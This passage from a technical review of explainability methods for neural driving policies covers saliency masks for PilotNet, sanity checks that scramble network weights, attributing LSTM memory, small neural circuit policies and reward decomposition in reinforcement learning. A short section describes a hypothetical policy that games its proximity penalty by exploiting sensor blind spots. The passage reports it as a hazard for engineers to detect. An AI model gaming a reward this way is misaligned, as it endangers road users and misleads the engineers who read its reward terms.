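with c a constant, and argue that the two are close when the filters are small. But the weights have dropped out of the simpler formula. Weights can be negative, while activations after a ReLU cannot, so the mask has no way to represent a pixel that suppresses a feature.

If a network only steers, an image region that activates its deepest convolutional layer probably matters to steering, because training shaped the convolutional layers to reduce the steering error. But this is an assumption about training, and it needs to be checked for each network.

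Bojarski and colleagues tested the method on networks they trained on 190,000 frames from a public driving dataset. The masks were diffuse early in training and later concentrated on lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left marking disappeared and the highlight moved to the right one, while the steering error went from −2.65 to 3.21 degrees. On a sharp bend where the error reached −20.74 degrees, the mask highlighted only a poor cue. A debugging tool should reveal such things, but these examples are single frames that the researchers picked.

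One of the two networks took frames 640 pixels wide and 135 high, and its deepest layer had 128 maps, each 17 cells wide and one cell high. The average of these maps could therefore separate the left of the road from the right, but it could not show vertical position. All the vertical detail in the masks came from shallower layers, where, by the method's reasoning, more of the activity is irrelevant.

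The masks looked similar to those from LRP, and each took 2.0 milliseconds to compute, against 24.6 for LRP on the same graphics card. Bojarski and colleagues compared the masks by eye and said that no standard measure of quality existed.

### PilotNet and the shift test

A year later NVIDIA tested the masks on PilotNet with an intervention. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes PilotNet as a network of nine layers. The first normalises the image and stays fixed during training. Five convolutional layers follow, three with 5-by-5 filters that move two pixels at a time and two with 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, and then three fully connected layers lead to the output. The input is a single frame from a forward-facing camera, split into one plane for brightness and two for colour. The output,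 as in Kim and Canny's network, is the inverse turning radius, 1/r, which is zero when the car goes straight.

NVIDIA trained PilotNet to imitate recorded human driving. It added altered frames that simulated a car off-centre or angled away from the direction of the lane, and paired each with the steering command that would bring the car back to the middle.

The masks highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars. On a street without markings they highlighted the parked cars along its edge, and elsewhere the grass beside the road. They did not highlight a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. In one frame they highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, had never appeared in the training data.

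The highlighted regions look sensible, but that doesn't show that the steering depended on them. To test this, Bojarski and colleagues divided each frame into a highlighted part, containing every pixel whose mask value exceeded a threshold plus a 30-pixel margin, and a background containing the rest. They shifted the highlighted part alone sideways, then the background alone, and finally the whole frame. For each size of shift, they recorded the median change in 1/r over 200 images.

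Shifting the highlighted part of the frame changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and nearly as much as shifting the whole frame did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The paper plots these responses and describes them qualitatively, but gives no ratio between them.

The test shows that, in a typical frame, most of what influences PilotNet's steering lies in or near the highlighted regions. This is consistent with PilotNet's training, which paired simulated shifts of the car with corrected steering.

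The experiment shows less about individual objects. The highlighted part moved as one piece, so the whole response could have come from lane lines, with no contribution from parked cars. The 30-pixel margin on every side also enlarges the highlighted regions, turning a single bright pixel into a patch about 61 pixels across. That is the width of the image area beneath one cell of PilotNet's last convolutional layer, and Bojarski and colleagues chose the margin by trial and error to compensate for the wide area each cell covers. A median over 200 images can also hide frames in which the background mattered a great deal.

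The more serious gap is that the experiment included no other mask for comparison. A simple program that finds edges in the lower half of a picture would also mark lane lines, kerbs and the bottoms of cars. Shifting those regions might have moved the steering just as much, even though such a program contains no information about PilotNet.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this concern in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A map that explains a network should change when the network does. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. The classifier no longer worked after the first replacements, so a map that still looked the same could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned.

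The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same throughout, even when every weight was random. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. But Grad-CAM's result depends somewhat on the measure. By structural similarity, a score of how alike two pictures look, its maps from the large classifier Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

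Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input both still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also changed little. When they kept the signs of the scores, however, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, a change that someone looking at the picture would have missed.

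They also shuffled the training labels, trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

A very small network that applies one 3-by-3 filter, then a ReLU, and adds up the results shows where the outlines come from. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring ReLUs are active. In a uniform area they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge appears in the map whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from real networks with the output of an edge detector and found some of the maps strikingly similar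 to it.

This confusion is especially easy in road scenes because lane markings, kerbs and vehicle outlines are all edges. A map that only marked edges would look like one from a network that attends to what a careful driver watches.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, but part of the result can be predicted because the method computes its masks from the convolutional layers alone. Scrambling PilotNet's three fully connected layers would make its steering useless but leave its masks unchanged. The shift test still shows that the highlighted regions mattered to one trained network, but the masks would have looked just as good if those regions had not mattered.

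Sixt and colleagues ran the scrambling test on more methods and found that most of those that alter the backward calculation also failed, including LRP with the z⁺ rule. They traced the failure to matrix multiplication. Each layer passes relevance back by multiplying it by a matrix, and under the z⁺ rule these matrices have no negative entries. The product of many such matrices tends towards a form in which every column points in the same direction.

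The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows the effect. Multiplying by it once turns a starting relevance of (1, 0) into (2, 1), and a starting relevance of (0, 1) into (1, 2). After four multiplications the results are (41, 40) and (40, 41), which are almost the same even though the starting points were completely different. In a deep network, the late layers, which determine the output, can then do little except scale the map. For a picture classifier, Sixt and colleagues found that the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. An engineer could not use such a map to find out what pushed a car left rather than right.

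### Replies to the test

Critics agreed that a map should depend on the network but disputed what the test measures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map of a trained network and an arbitrary map of a random one may both cover the digit, in which case their similarity comes from the task.

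Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct answer differed from the one in the original tests. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from one group of categories mattered. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the original results do not justify rejecting Guided Backpropagation, and that a test both methods can pass is too weak to distinguish between them.

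Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test's scoring unfairly favors noisy maps, because maps score better the more they differ before and after scrambling. They proved that a map of random, unrelated pixels gets close to the best possible score on structural similarity. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

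Binder and colleagues also questioned how much a map should change when the network is scrambled. Scrambling from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. They ran a different test on 1,000 photographs, blurring the regions each map scored highest and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than the gradient, the reverse of their order in the scrambling test.

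They recommend using scrambling only to check whether a map responds to the network at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but the objection to the z⁺ rule still stands, because the identical maps for cat and spaniel came from one intact network, and neither noise nor leftover early layers can explain them. The blurring test is also limited, because a map that covers the only object in a photograph will score well whether or not it depends on the output.

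Revising the test has changed its results only slightly. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove the advantage noise gave some methods. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. They also proposed scrambling the whole network at once and measuring how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps directly. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best, and none produced maps that became as disordered as a random map.

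*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives a theoretical explanation for why some maps hardly change. It considers a network with one hidden layer and many random filters. The ReLU switches off the filters that point away from the input. Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule also discard negative terms during the backward pass, which leaves a sum of filters that point roughly towards the input. With enough filters, this sum is nearly the input image, so even a random network produces a recognisable picture of its input.

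Zheng and colleagues propose reading such maps as the input information the network used, rather than as importance scores. That reading may hold for a trained network, but a random network produces a similar map without having learned to use anything. The older objection still applies when the goal is to find out why a car steered left.

Researchers still use the test in the modest role that Binder and colleagues suggested. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both kinds of scrambling to networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to driving than image classification is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled a new image classifier and reported that its maps changed greatly. On a steering network, an engineer can run the check in minutes by scrambling the fully connected layers, redrawing the map and comparing it with the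 original. A map that stays the same cannot explain the steering, but even if the map changes, the engineer still has to alter the highlighted parts of the frame to find out which ones the steering depends on.

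## Why memory makes recurrent driving networks hard to explain

If a car slowed for a reason that isn't in the current frame, altering parts of that frame can't reveal it. In a recurrent network, the reason may be only in the hidden state, the network's memory of earlier frames. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the best-known design for this kind of memory, and Kim and Canny's model contains one.

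Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning to remember events far in the past. As Grigorescu and colleagues explain, training sends the error signal back through every time step and multiplies it at each one. After many steps the signal has almost vanished, so the weights barely adjust to those early events. The LSTM reduces this problem with a separate memory and three gates that control it.

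### Two frames through an LSTM

At each frame an LSTM computes

iₜ = σ(Wᵢxₜ + Uᵢhₜ₋₁ + bᵢ)

kₜ = σ(Wₖxₜ + Uₖhₜ₋₁ + bₖ)

oₜ = σ(Wₒxₜ + Uₒhₜ₋₁ + bₒ)

mₜ = tanh(Wₘxₜ + Uₘhₜ₋₁ + bₘ)

cₜ = iₜmₜ + kₜcₜ₋₁

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

Here xₜ holds the features that the convolutional layers compute from the frame, the W and U are learned weights, and the b are learned constants. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The memory cₜ is a list of numbers, one per cell. The input gate iₜ sets how much of the new content mₜ enters the memory. The gate kₜ, usually called the forget gate, sets how much of the old memory stays, so a value near 1 keeps nearly all of it. The output gate oₜ sets how much of the memory reaches hₜ, from which the network computes its command.

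Suppose an LSTM has one cell and one input x, which is 1 when a pedestrian is visible and 0 otherwise. The U weights are zero to keep the arithmetic short. The input gate is σ(4x − 2), the new content is tanh(2x), and the other two gates are each σ(3), or about 0.95. The network sets the speed to 50 − 30h km/h. A pedestrian stands at the kerb in frame 1, and a parked van hides her in frame 2.

| | Frame 1, pedestrian visible | Frame 2, pedestrian hidden | Frame 2, had she never appeared |
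|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input gate i | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| New content m | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory c | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Output h | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Speed (km/h) | 30.3 | 30.9 | 50 |

The speeds in the last two columns differ by 19 km/h, even though frame 2 is the same in both. Frame 2 adds nothing to the memory, so a map that multiplies each gradient by its input is blank. The plain gradient is about −3.8 km/h per unit of x. It measures how much further the car would slow if a pedestrian came into view now, but it doesn't explain why the car is already slow. Covering parts of frame 2 doesn't explain this either, because there is no pedestrian in it to cover.

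### What memory adds to the difficulty

Hasani's (2020) thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, gives five reasons why recurrent controllers are hard to interpret: they have many neurons, their inputs are large images, their weights mix the image features together, they combine everything nonlinearly, and they contain feedback loops. Only the feedback loops distinguish a recurrent network from a convolutional one. The loops cause several problems, some of which also affect a convolutional network that receives several frames at once.

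Recurrent driving networks are hard to explain partly because their output can depend on earlier frames, with no fixed limit on how far back. A car may be slow because of brake lights two frames ago, a pedestrian twenty frames ago and a sign before that. A convolutional network that takes a stack of four frames has a milder version of this problem, since an engineer can map what influenced the output in each of the four and knows that earlier frames had no effect.

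The numbers in the hidden state also don't correspond to positions in the image. The same is true of the fully connected layers in a convolutional network, but everything that reaches those layers has first passed through feature maps that do have positions, whether the network takes one frame or four as input. In an LSTM, the command depends partly on the previous state, which bypasses the current frame's feature maps.

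Gates make it harder to attribute a recurrent network's output to its inputs because they multiply signals. If a signal of 0.8 is multiplied by a gate value of 0.5, the result is 0.4. Setting either one to zero removes the full 0.4, so their contributions, measured this way, add up to twice the result. The signal and the gate may also depend on different things, such as a remembered pedestrian and a traffic light that has just changed. A plain convolutional network has less of this problem, however many frames it receives, because it mostly adds weighted signals. But its ReLUs do switch signals on and off, and networks with attention weights multiply signals much as an LSTM does.

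Finally, gradients fade. In the one-cell example, the effect of frame 1 on the memory is multiplied by 0.95 with each frame, which leaves 38% after 20 frames. With a forget gate at 0.5, less than a millionth would remain. Grigorescu and colleagues note that gradients also fade in very deep networks without loops, but their depth is fixed, while a recurrent network adds a step with every frame.

A small gradient is accurate if the network no longer retains information about an earlier input, but misleading if a cell has saturated, meaning that tanh or a gate has reached the flat part of its curve. The same problem occurs when a convolutional network's output has levelled off.

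### Following the influence back through the frames

A recurrent network's loop can be unrolled into one copy of the layers per frame. Backpropagation can then run from the current command to the pixels of every earlier frame and produce a saliency map for each. *LSTMVis* (2016), a paper on a tool for viewing hidden states, cites work that applied the same idea to language, using gradients to find the important words in a text.

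Relevance scores are easy to read when the input is text, because each time step is a word with one score. In driving, each time step is an image, so its scores form a map. Hasani trained his driving networks on sequences of 16 frames, which gives 16 maps for one steering command. A practical way to read them is to add up the scores within each frame and look only at the maps with the largest totals.

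In the example with the hidden pedestrian, the gradient identifies the right frame but accounts for less than half of the pedestrian's effect. The gradient of the speed in frame 2 with respect to frame 1 is about −8 km/h, but removing the pedestrian from frame 1 changes that speed by 19 km/h. The two values differ because the cell has partly saturated.

To get the full figure by intervention, an engineer erases the pedestrian from frame 1 and runs both frames again, and the network outputs 50 km/h. Real video takes more care because a pedestrian usually appears in many frames. Erasing her from only one may change little, since the network stores her in memory again when it processes the next. The later frames also no longer match the edited scene, because a car that had not slowed would have been further down the road and recorded something else.

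A quicker check is to reset the state to zero just before the current frame. If the command stays the same, the memory made no difference. Here it changes from 30.9 to 50 km/h, so something in the past mattered, and the engineer can start looking for the frame it came from. The reset can mislead if the network was never trained with an empty state in the middle of a drive, so replacing the state with one from a similar stretch of road is probably safer.

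### Reading the state directly

Another approach is to examine what the state contains instead of analyzing the frames. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, using LSTMs that predict text one character at a time. They found individual cells that tracked the length of a line, or whether the text was inside quotation marks or brackets. A closing bracket can come long after the opening one, so these cells hold information that a map of the current input could not show.

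Most cells do not record just one thing. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes a many-to-many relation between hidden units and words, in which a unit responds to many words and a word affects many units. A driving network may similarly store information about a pedestrian across dozens of cells that each also record other things.

Cells are easier to label in text than in driving, because anyone can see where a bracket opens. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) presents a method that needs no labels. As Hasani describes it, the method measures how each cell responds to a sudden step and to a sine wave, then ranks the cells by features of those responses. Removing cells then shows how these features relate to the network's accuracy. The method describes how a cell behaves, such as whether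 it reacts fast or slowly, but doesn't identify what the cell represents on the road.

A probe looks for a chosen quantity in the whole state. It is a small model, often just a weighted sum,

q̂ₜ = w · hₜ + b,

that an engineer fits on recorded drives to predict, say, the distance to a pedestrian whom the van now hides. If the prediction works on new drives, the state contains the distance, even if no single cell does. The regressions that compare network layers with the visual cortex work in the same way and have the same weakness. The network may hold the distance without using it, and a probe could equally find the car's own last command, which some policies learn to copy. To test whether the distance matters, the engineer can shift the state along w, as if the pedestrian were nearer, and check whether the car slows.

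Probes find only what someone thought to look for. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, instead studied how the state moves when nobody interferes with it. Their method looks for fixed points, states that the network would keep forever if its input stayed the same:

h* = f(x, h*).

It also looks for slow points, where the state changes only slightly from step to step. Near such a point, a linear approximation describes the motion:

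hₜ₊₁ − h* ≈ J(hₜ − h*),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state. In the one-cell example with no pedestrian in view, the memory has a fixed point at zero and J is just the number 0.95. The memory of the pedestrian therefore halves about every 14 frames. In a larger network, J shrinks different patterns at different rates. A pattern that J multiplies by 0.99 still has about a third of its strength after 100 frames, while one that J multiplies by 0.5 is practically gone after ten. The slow patterns are the network's long-term memory, and finding them requires no guess about what they mean.

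*Opening the black box* demonstrates the method on three trained networks. One stored three yes-or-no values, one produced sine waves that depended on its input, and one averaged its last two inputs. In each case, the fixed and slow points and the linear approximations around them were enough to work out how the network did its task.

The network that stores yes-or-no values also shows how gradients through time can fail to show the influence of an old signal. Once the network has settled into its "yes" state, the gradient with respect to that signal is close to zero because a slightly weaker signal would have led to the same state, even though the opposite signal would have led to "no". Finding the network's fixed points reveals both resting states, and therefore that the old signal still determines the output.

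Fixed-point analysis is harder to apply to driving because the camera image keeps changing. An engineer would have to freeze the input, for example at the features of an empty straight road, and the fixed points would describe the network only for that input. This might work reasonably well for the hidden pedestrian, where the question is what the network does with an old memory while little else happens.

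### A controller with 19 neurons

Some researchers have made the state smaller instead of finding better ways to read a large one. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) steered a car with a recurrent network of 19 neurons and 253 connections, which receives 32 features from a convolutional network. They call the design a neural circuit policy, and its wiring loosely follows the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

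*Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), which builds on this design, describes the wiring. Sensory neurons pass signals forward to interneurons, which connect in loops with command neurons. The command neurons pass signals forward to the motor neurons that produce the output. Most possible connections are missing, as in the worm, whose wiring is close to 90% sparse. The earlier *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) used such a circuit to park a small robot and compared each neuron's activity with that of the motor neurons to work out its part in the manoeuvre.

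The neurons are of a type called liquid time-constant. The value v of each one follows a differential equation, which in its usual form is

dv/dt = −(1/τ + g)v + gA,

where g is a positive function of the incoming signals, and τ and A are constants that training sets. The neuron's reaction time is τ/(1 + τg), so it depends on the input. If τ is one second, the neuron takes about a second to respond when g is 0 and a fifth of a second when g is 4. For each neuron an engineer can therefore record both its value and how fast it is currently reacting.

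A computer has to solve these equations in many small steps, which is slow. In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021) developed a successor to avoid this slow process.

In the driving tests Hasani describes, the car drove laps of a private track with narrow roads and no lane markings. The network controlled only the steering, and the speed was a constant 4.47 metres per second (about 16 km/h). Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and counted a crash. Each model drove five laps with clean images and two at each of three levels of random noise. The strongest noise had a variance of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so its typical size was more than half the full range.

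The three recurrent controllers had convolutional layers of the same design in front of them. The controllers were an LSTM, an older continuous-time recurrent network, and the neural circuit policy.

| | LSTM | Continuous-time network | Neural circuit policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 64 | 64 | 19 |
| Connections | 24,640 | 6,112 | 253 |
| Trainable values in the controller | 24,897 | 6,273 | 1,065 |
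| Squared error on held-out recordings | 3.70 | 4.62 | 5.09 |
| Activity that one component explains | 51% | 60% | 92% |

The LSTM had the lowest error on recordings, but it drove poorly on the track when there was noise, while the neural circuit policy stayed on the road best. Again, the models' ranking by open-loop error differed from their ranking by driving. The noise test was extreme, though, and resistance to heavy static may not carry over to rain, glare or an unfamiliar road.

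The last row of the table comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of neurons that captures the most of their joint variation. For the neural circuit policy, this sum captured 92% of the variation and took different values on straights and in curves. Hasani takes this as evidence that the network learned the basic manoeuvres concisely. But the 19 neurons all feed a single steering output, so they may vary together simply by following the steering, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. A purely convolutional network with about five million weights reached 83% in the same tests.

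Hasani also plotted single neurons on a map of the track. One interneuron became active in left turns and reacted faster there, while the motor neuron reacted more slowly in turns than on straights. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), he says that researchers can identify every cell's role in any driving decision, and that larger deep-learning models cannot match this. The plots don't fully support his claim, because they show when a neuron is active but not whether it causes the turn. With 19 neurons, the claim is easy to test by switching off one neuron at a time and driving the same lap.

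The claim also covers only a small part of the system. The controller has 1,065 trainable values, just over 1% of the total. The other 79,420 are in an ordinary convolutional network that turns the image into the 32 features the neurons receive. A complete account of the 19 neurons would explain how those features become a steering command, but not what the features respond to.

Hasani examined the convolutional layers with VisualBackProp. The masks for the neural circuit policy highlighted the horizon, while those for the LSTM mostly highlighted the roadside and changed with the lighting. But VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional layers, so the masks can show that training with different controllers produced different convolutional layers, but not that any controller steered by the horizon.

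### A later test of readability

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compared small controllers by how easily one can interpret their neurons. The controllers were trained on about 200,000 pairs of images and commands, then followed lanes in a simulator built from real driving data. Hasani and Daniela Rus worked on both this study and the original, so it is not an independent check.

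For each neuron, Wang and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the car's situation that ends in a prediction of the neuron's response. One path through the tree might be "right of the lane centre, and pointing left". They treated each path as a behaviour, measured how much information each neuron's activity gives about it, and subtracted the second-highest value from the highest. This difference, scaled and corrected for overlap between behaviours, is the mutual information gap. A gap near 1 means that only one neuron tracks the behaviour, and a gap near 0 means that at least two track it equally well.

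The neural circuit policy had an average gap of 0.39, nearly twice the LSTM's 0.20. On a second measure, which tests whether each neuron is consistently tied to one behaviour, the LSTM scored slightly higher (0.985 against 0.977). The closed-form successor had a gap of 0.14, about the same as a controller with no memory. This suggests that the sparse wiring contributes more to readability than the liquid equations, although the closed-form network differs in other ways too.

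Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers one time step at a time and describes only quantities that a person chose beforehand. Both limits matter for explaining memory. In lane following, they focused on the car's heading error and its distance from the lane centre, which are normally visible in the current frame, so finding a neuron that tracks them doesn't show what the network remembers.

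### Whether memory rules out explanation

A recurrent network can in principle be explained, because everything it keeps from the past passes through its state, which an engineer can record, reset or overwrite between any two frames. The state is also small. Hasani's LSTM carries 64 memory values and 64 outputs from one frame to the next, while each frame contains 46,800 colour values. Memory is therefore a convenient place to intervene, perhaps a better one than the image. But an overlay on the current frame can fail to explain the network's output, because the cause may not be in that frame.

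The practical evidence is weaker. The clearest examples of readable memory come from networks that predict text, the fixed points come from small artificial tasks, and the driving studies mostly used neurons to read things that the camera could still see. A stronger demonstration would use a case like the pedestrian behind the van. The engineer would find the pattern in the network's state that records the pedestrian, erase it without changing the camera frame, and see whether the car speeds up.

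## Why policies learned from reward are hard to explain

A recurrent network's command can depend on earlier camera frames as well as the current one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is also shaped by future outcomes, because training favours whichever action leads to the most reward later. An engineer could find every part of the image that influenced such a policy and still not know which expected reward or penalty made the car slow down.

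### The value of an action

Grigorescu and colleagues describe driving as a repeating decision process. Each action earns a reward and changes the state of the world, which includes the car's position, heading and speed. The car's observations give only partial information about that state because, for example, its cameras cannot see behind a truck.

The central quantity is the action value, written Q(s, a). It is the total discounted reward to expect if the car takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards:

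Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over everything that might happen next. This is the quantity that a deep Q-network estimates, and the car takes the action with the highest value.

In *Carl-Lead*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained such a network in a driving simulator to cross busy junctions without traffic lights. Its input is three overhead views of the surroundings, built from lidar (laser distance measurements) and covering the last second. It outputs one Q for each of four target speeds, 0, 10, 20 and 30 km/h, while a separate program does the steering. The car receives a reward of v/30 ten times a second, where v is its speed in km/h, and a penalty of 50 for a collision. Five seconds at 30 km/h therefore earn enough reward to offset a collision, ignoring the discount.

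A reward like this one trades safety against speed. When merging into dense traffic, the trained policy completed 95.5% of trips without a collision, and the successful trips took 6.4 seconds on average. A carefully tuned rule-based program completed 99% but took 12.3 seconds.

Training uses the Bellman equation, which defines Q in terms of itself:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward for the current step, and s′ is the state that follows. Suppose the car slows to 10 km/h, which gives a reward of 0.33, and the best Q in the next state is 40. With Carl-Lead's γ of 0.99, the value of slowing is 0.33 + 39.6, or about 39.9. Almost all of that value comes from the network's own estimate for the next state, which training built in the same way from its estimates for later states.

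It is hard to find out where one of Carl-Lead's value estimates came from. With imitation learning, an engineer can look up what human drivers did in similar frames, but Carl-Lead had no such examples and learned its estimates from about 488,000 steps of trial and error.

### Two reasons to slow down

In this invented example, a car with Carl-Lead's reward approaches a junction in two scenes. In the first, a bus is crossing well ahead. If the car keeps its speed, it will have to stop and wait, but if it slows now, it can roll through behind the bus. In the second, a parked van hides a side road, and another car may pull out.

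| | Bus crossing ahead | Van hiding the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 10 km/h: expected progress | 41 | 41 |
| Slow to 10 km/h: expected collision cost | −1 | −1 |
| **Slow to 10 km/h: Q** | **40** | **40** |
| Stay at 30 km/h: expected progress | 36 | 47 |
| Stay at 30 km/h: expected collision cost | −1 | −12 |
| **Stay at 30 km/h: Q** | **35** | **35** |

The network outputs only the two rows marked Q, and these are the same in both scenes. With the bus, slowing is better because it gains 5 in progress at no extra risk. With the van, slowing loses 6 in progress but saves 11 in expected collisions.

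The danger in the second scene is another car that is out of sight and may not exist. A saliency map would probably highlight the bus in one scene and the van in the other, which would suggest that the car slowed for a visible vehicle both times. The value of slowing doesn't reveal the reason either, since it has the same two parts in both scenes. The reason becomes clear only when slowing is compared with the action the car didn't take.

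### Splitting Q into reward terms

To make that comparison, an engineer can train the network to output the parts of Q separately. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general form. The designer writes the reward as a sum of meaningful terms, and Q divides in the same way:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

where c stands for a type of reward, such as progress or collisions. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) trains a separate convolutional network for each term, using colour and depth images, and the robot takes the action with the highest sum. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses one network with several outputs. In a highway driving simulator, it learned about as well as a network with an undivided reward.

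The parts add up correctly only if every Q_c is based on the same future behaviour. If the collision part were based on the car always taking the safest next action, it would underestimate the danger from a policy also rewarded for speed.

The difference between two actions on each term is

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

For the bus, the differences between slowing and keeping speed are +5 for progress and 0 for collisions. For the van, they are −6 and +11. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from an Atari game with two reward terms, Gopher and Ground. Moving left without firing scored 0.882 on Gopher and 0.683 on Ground, while moving left and firing scored 0.486 and 0.73. Moving left without firing was therefore better by 0.396 on Gopher and worse by 0.047 on Ground.

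*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows these values as a bar for each term under each action. The bars become hard to read when there are many terms, so *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) also describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It lists the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In the van scene, that set contains only the collision term.

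Q can also be split by time, into the reward expected one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) does this, and can then draw a saliency map for a single future reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) splits Q by both time and reward term, and uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns each term separately. For the van, the combined split would show how many steps ahead the network predicts a collision and how much that possibility contributes to Q.

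Reward decomposition addresses the question that a saliency map leaves open, but the terms don't always separate cleanly. If a crash ends the drive, it also ends the reward for speed, so the speed term reflects some of the danger. The values are also predictions and may be wrong, and they don't show which part of the scene produced them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* therefore proposes drawing a saliency map for each Q_c as well.

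### When the policy exploits the reward

Decomposition can explain a decision only in terms of the reward that the designer wrote. Grigorescu and colleagues describe a car that receives a penalty for driving too close to other vehicles. The car learns to avoid the penalty by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors so that it can't detect how close it is. They offer this as an illustration and report no experiment.

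If the penalty for driving too close depends on the distance that the car's own sensors measure, a policy could avoid it by following another vehicle from an angle at which the sensors lose track of that vehicle. This would avoid the penalty as effectively as keeping a safe distance, perhaps without losing speed, so training would not favour the safe solution.

Splitting Q would not expose the problem. The proximity term would be close to zero, accurately predicting almost no penalty, and an engineer could easily take this to mean that the car is keeping its distance. In a simulator, the engineer can check the term against the true distance, which doesn't depend on the car's sensors. Grigorescu and colleagues argue that such hazards fit within ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, because they can be traced to a fault in the reward, but this assumes that someone notices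 the behaviour.

### Saliency maps for values and actions

Carl-Lead's designers used a gradient map to examine their policy. The map shows how strongly each input pixel affects the Q of the chosen action:

G = |∇ₛ Q(s, a*)|, with a* = argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

Cai and colleagues drew the map at three moments during a left turn across traffic. In the first two, as the car slowed and crept forward, the bright areas lay around the nearby vehicles. In the third, when the way was clear and the car accelerated, the bright areas were scattered along the route ahead. Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy pays reasonable attention to its surroundings, but they did not test this by removing or moving a vehicle.

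The formula also measures something other than the choice between speeds. Carl-Lead's network computes Q in two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean(A).

V is the value of the situation, and A is the advantage of one action over the others. A pixel that raises V by 5 raises the Q of all four speeds by 5, so it shows up in the map without affecting the car's decision. To explain why the car slowed instead of keeping its speed, an engineer should take the gradient of the difference between the two Q values. The absolute value also hides whether a vehicle made the situation look better or worse.

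Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents to be of generally poor quality and replaced them with perturbation saliency. Their method blurs a small region of the frame and measures how much the output changes:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(x) − π(x̃ᵢⱼ)‖².

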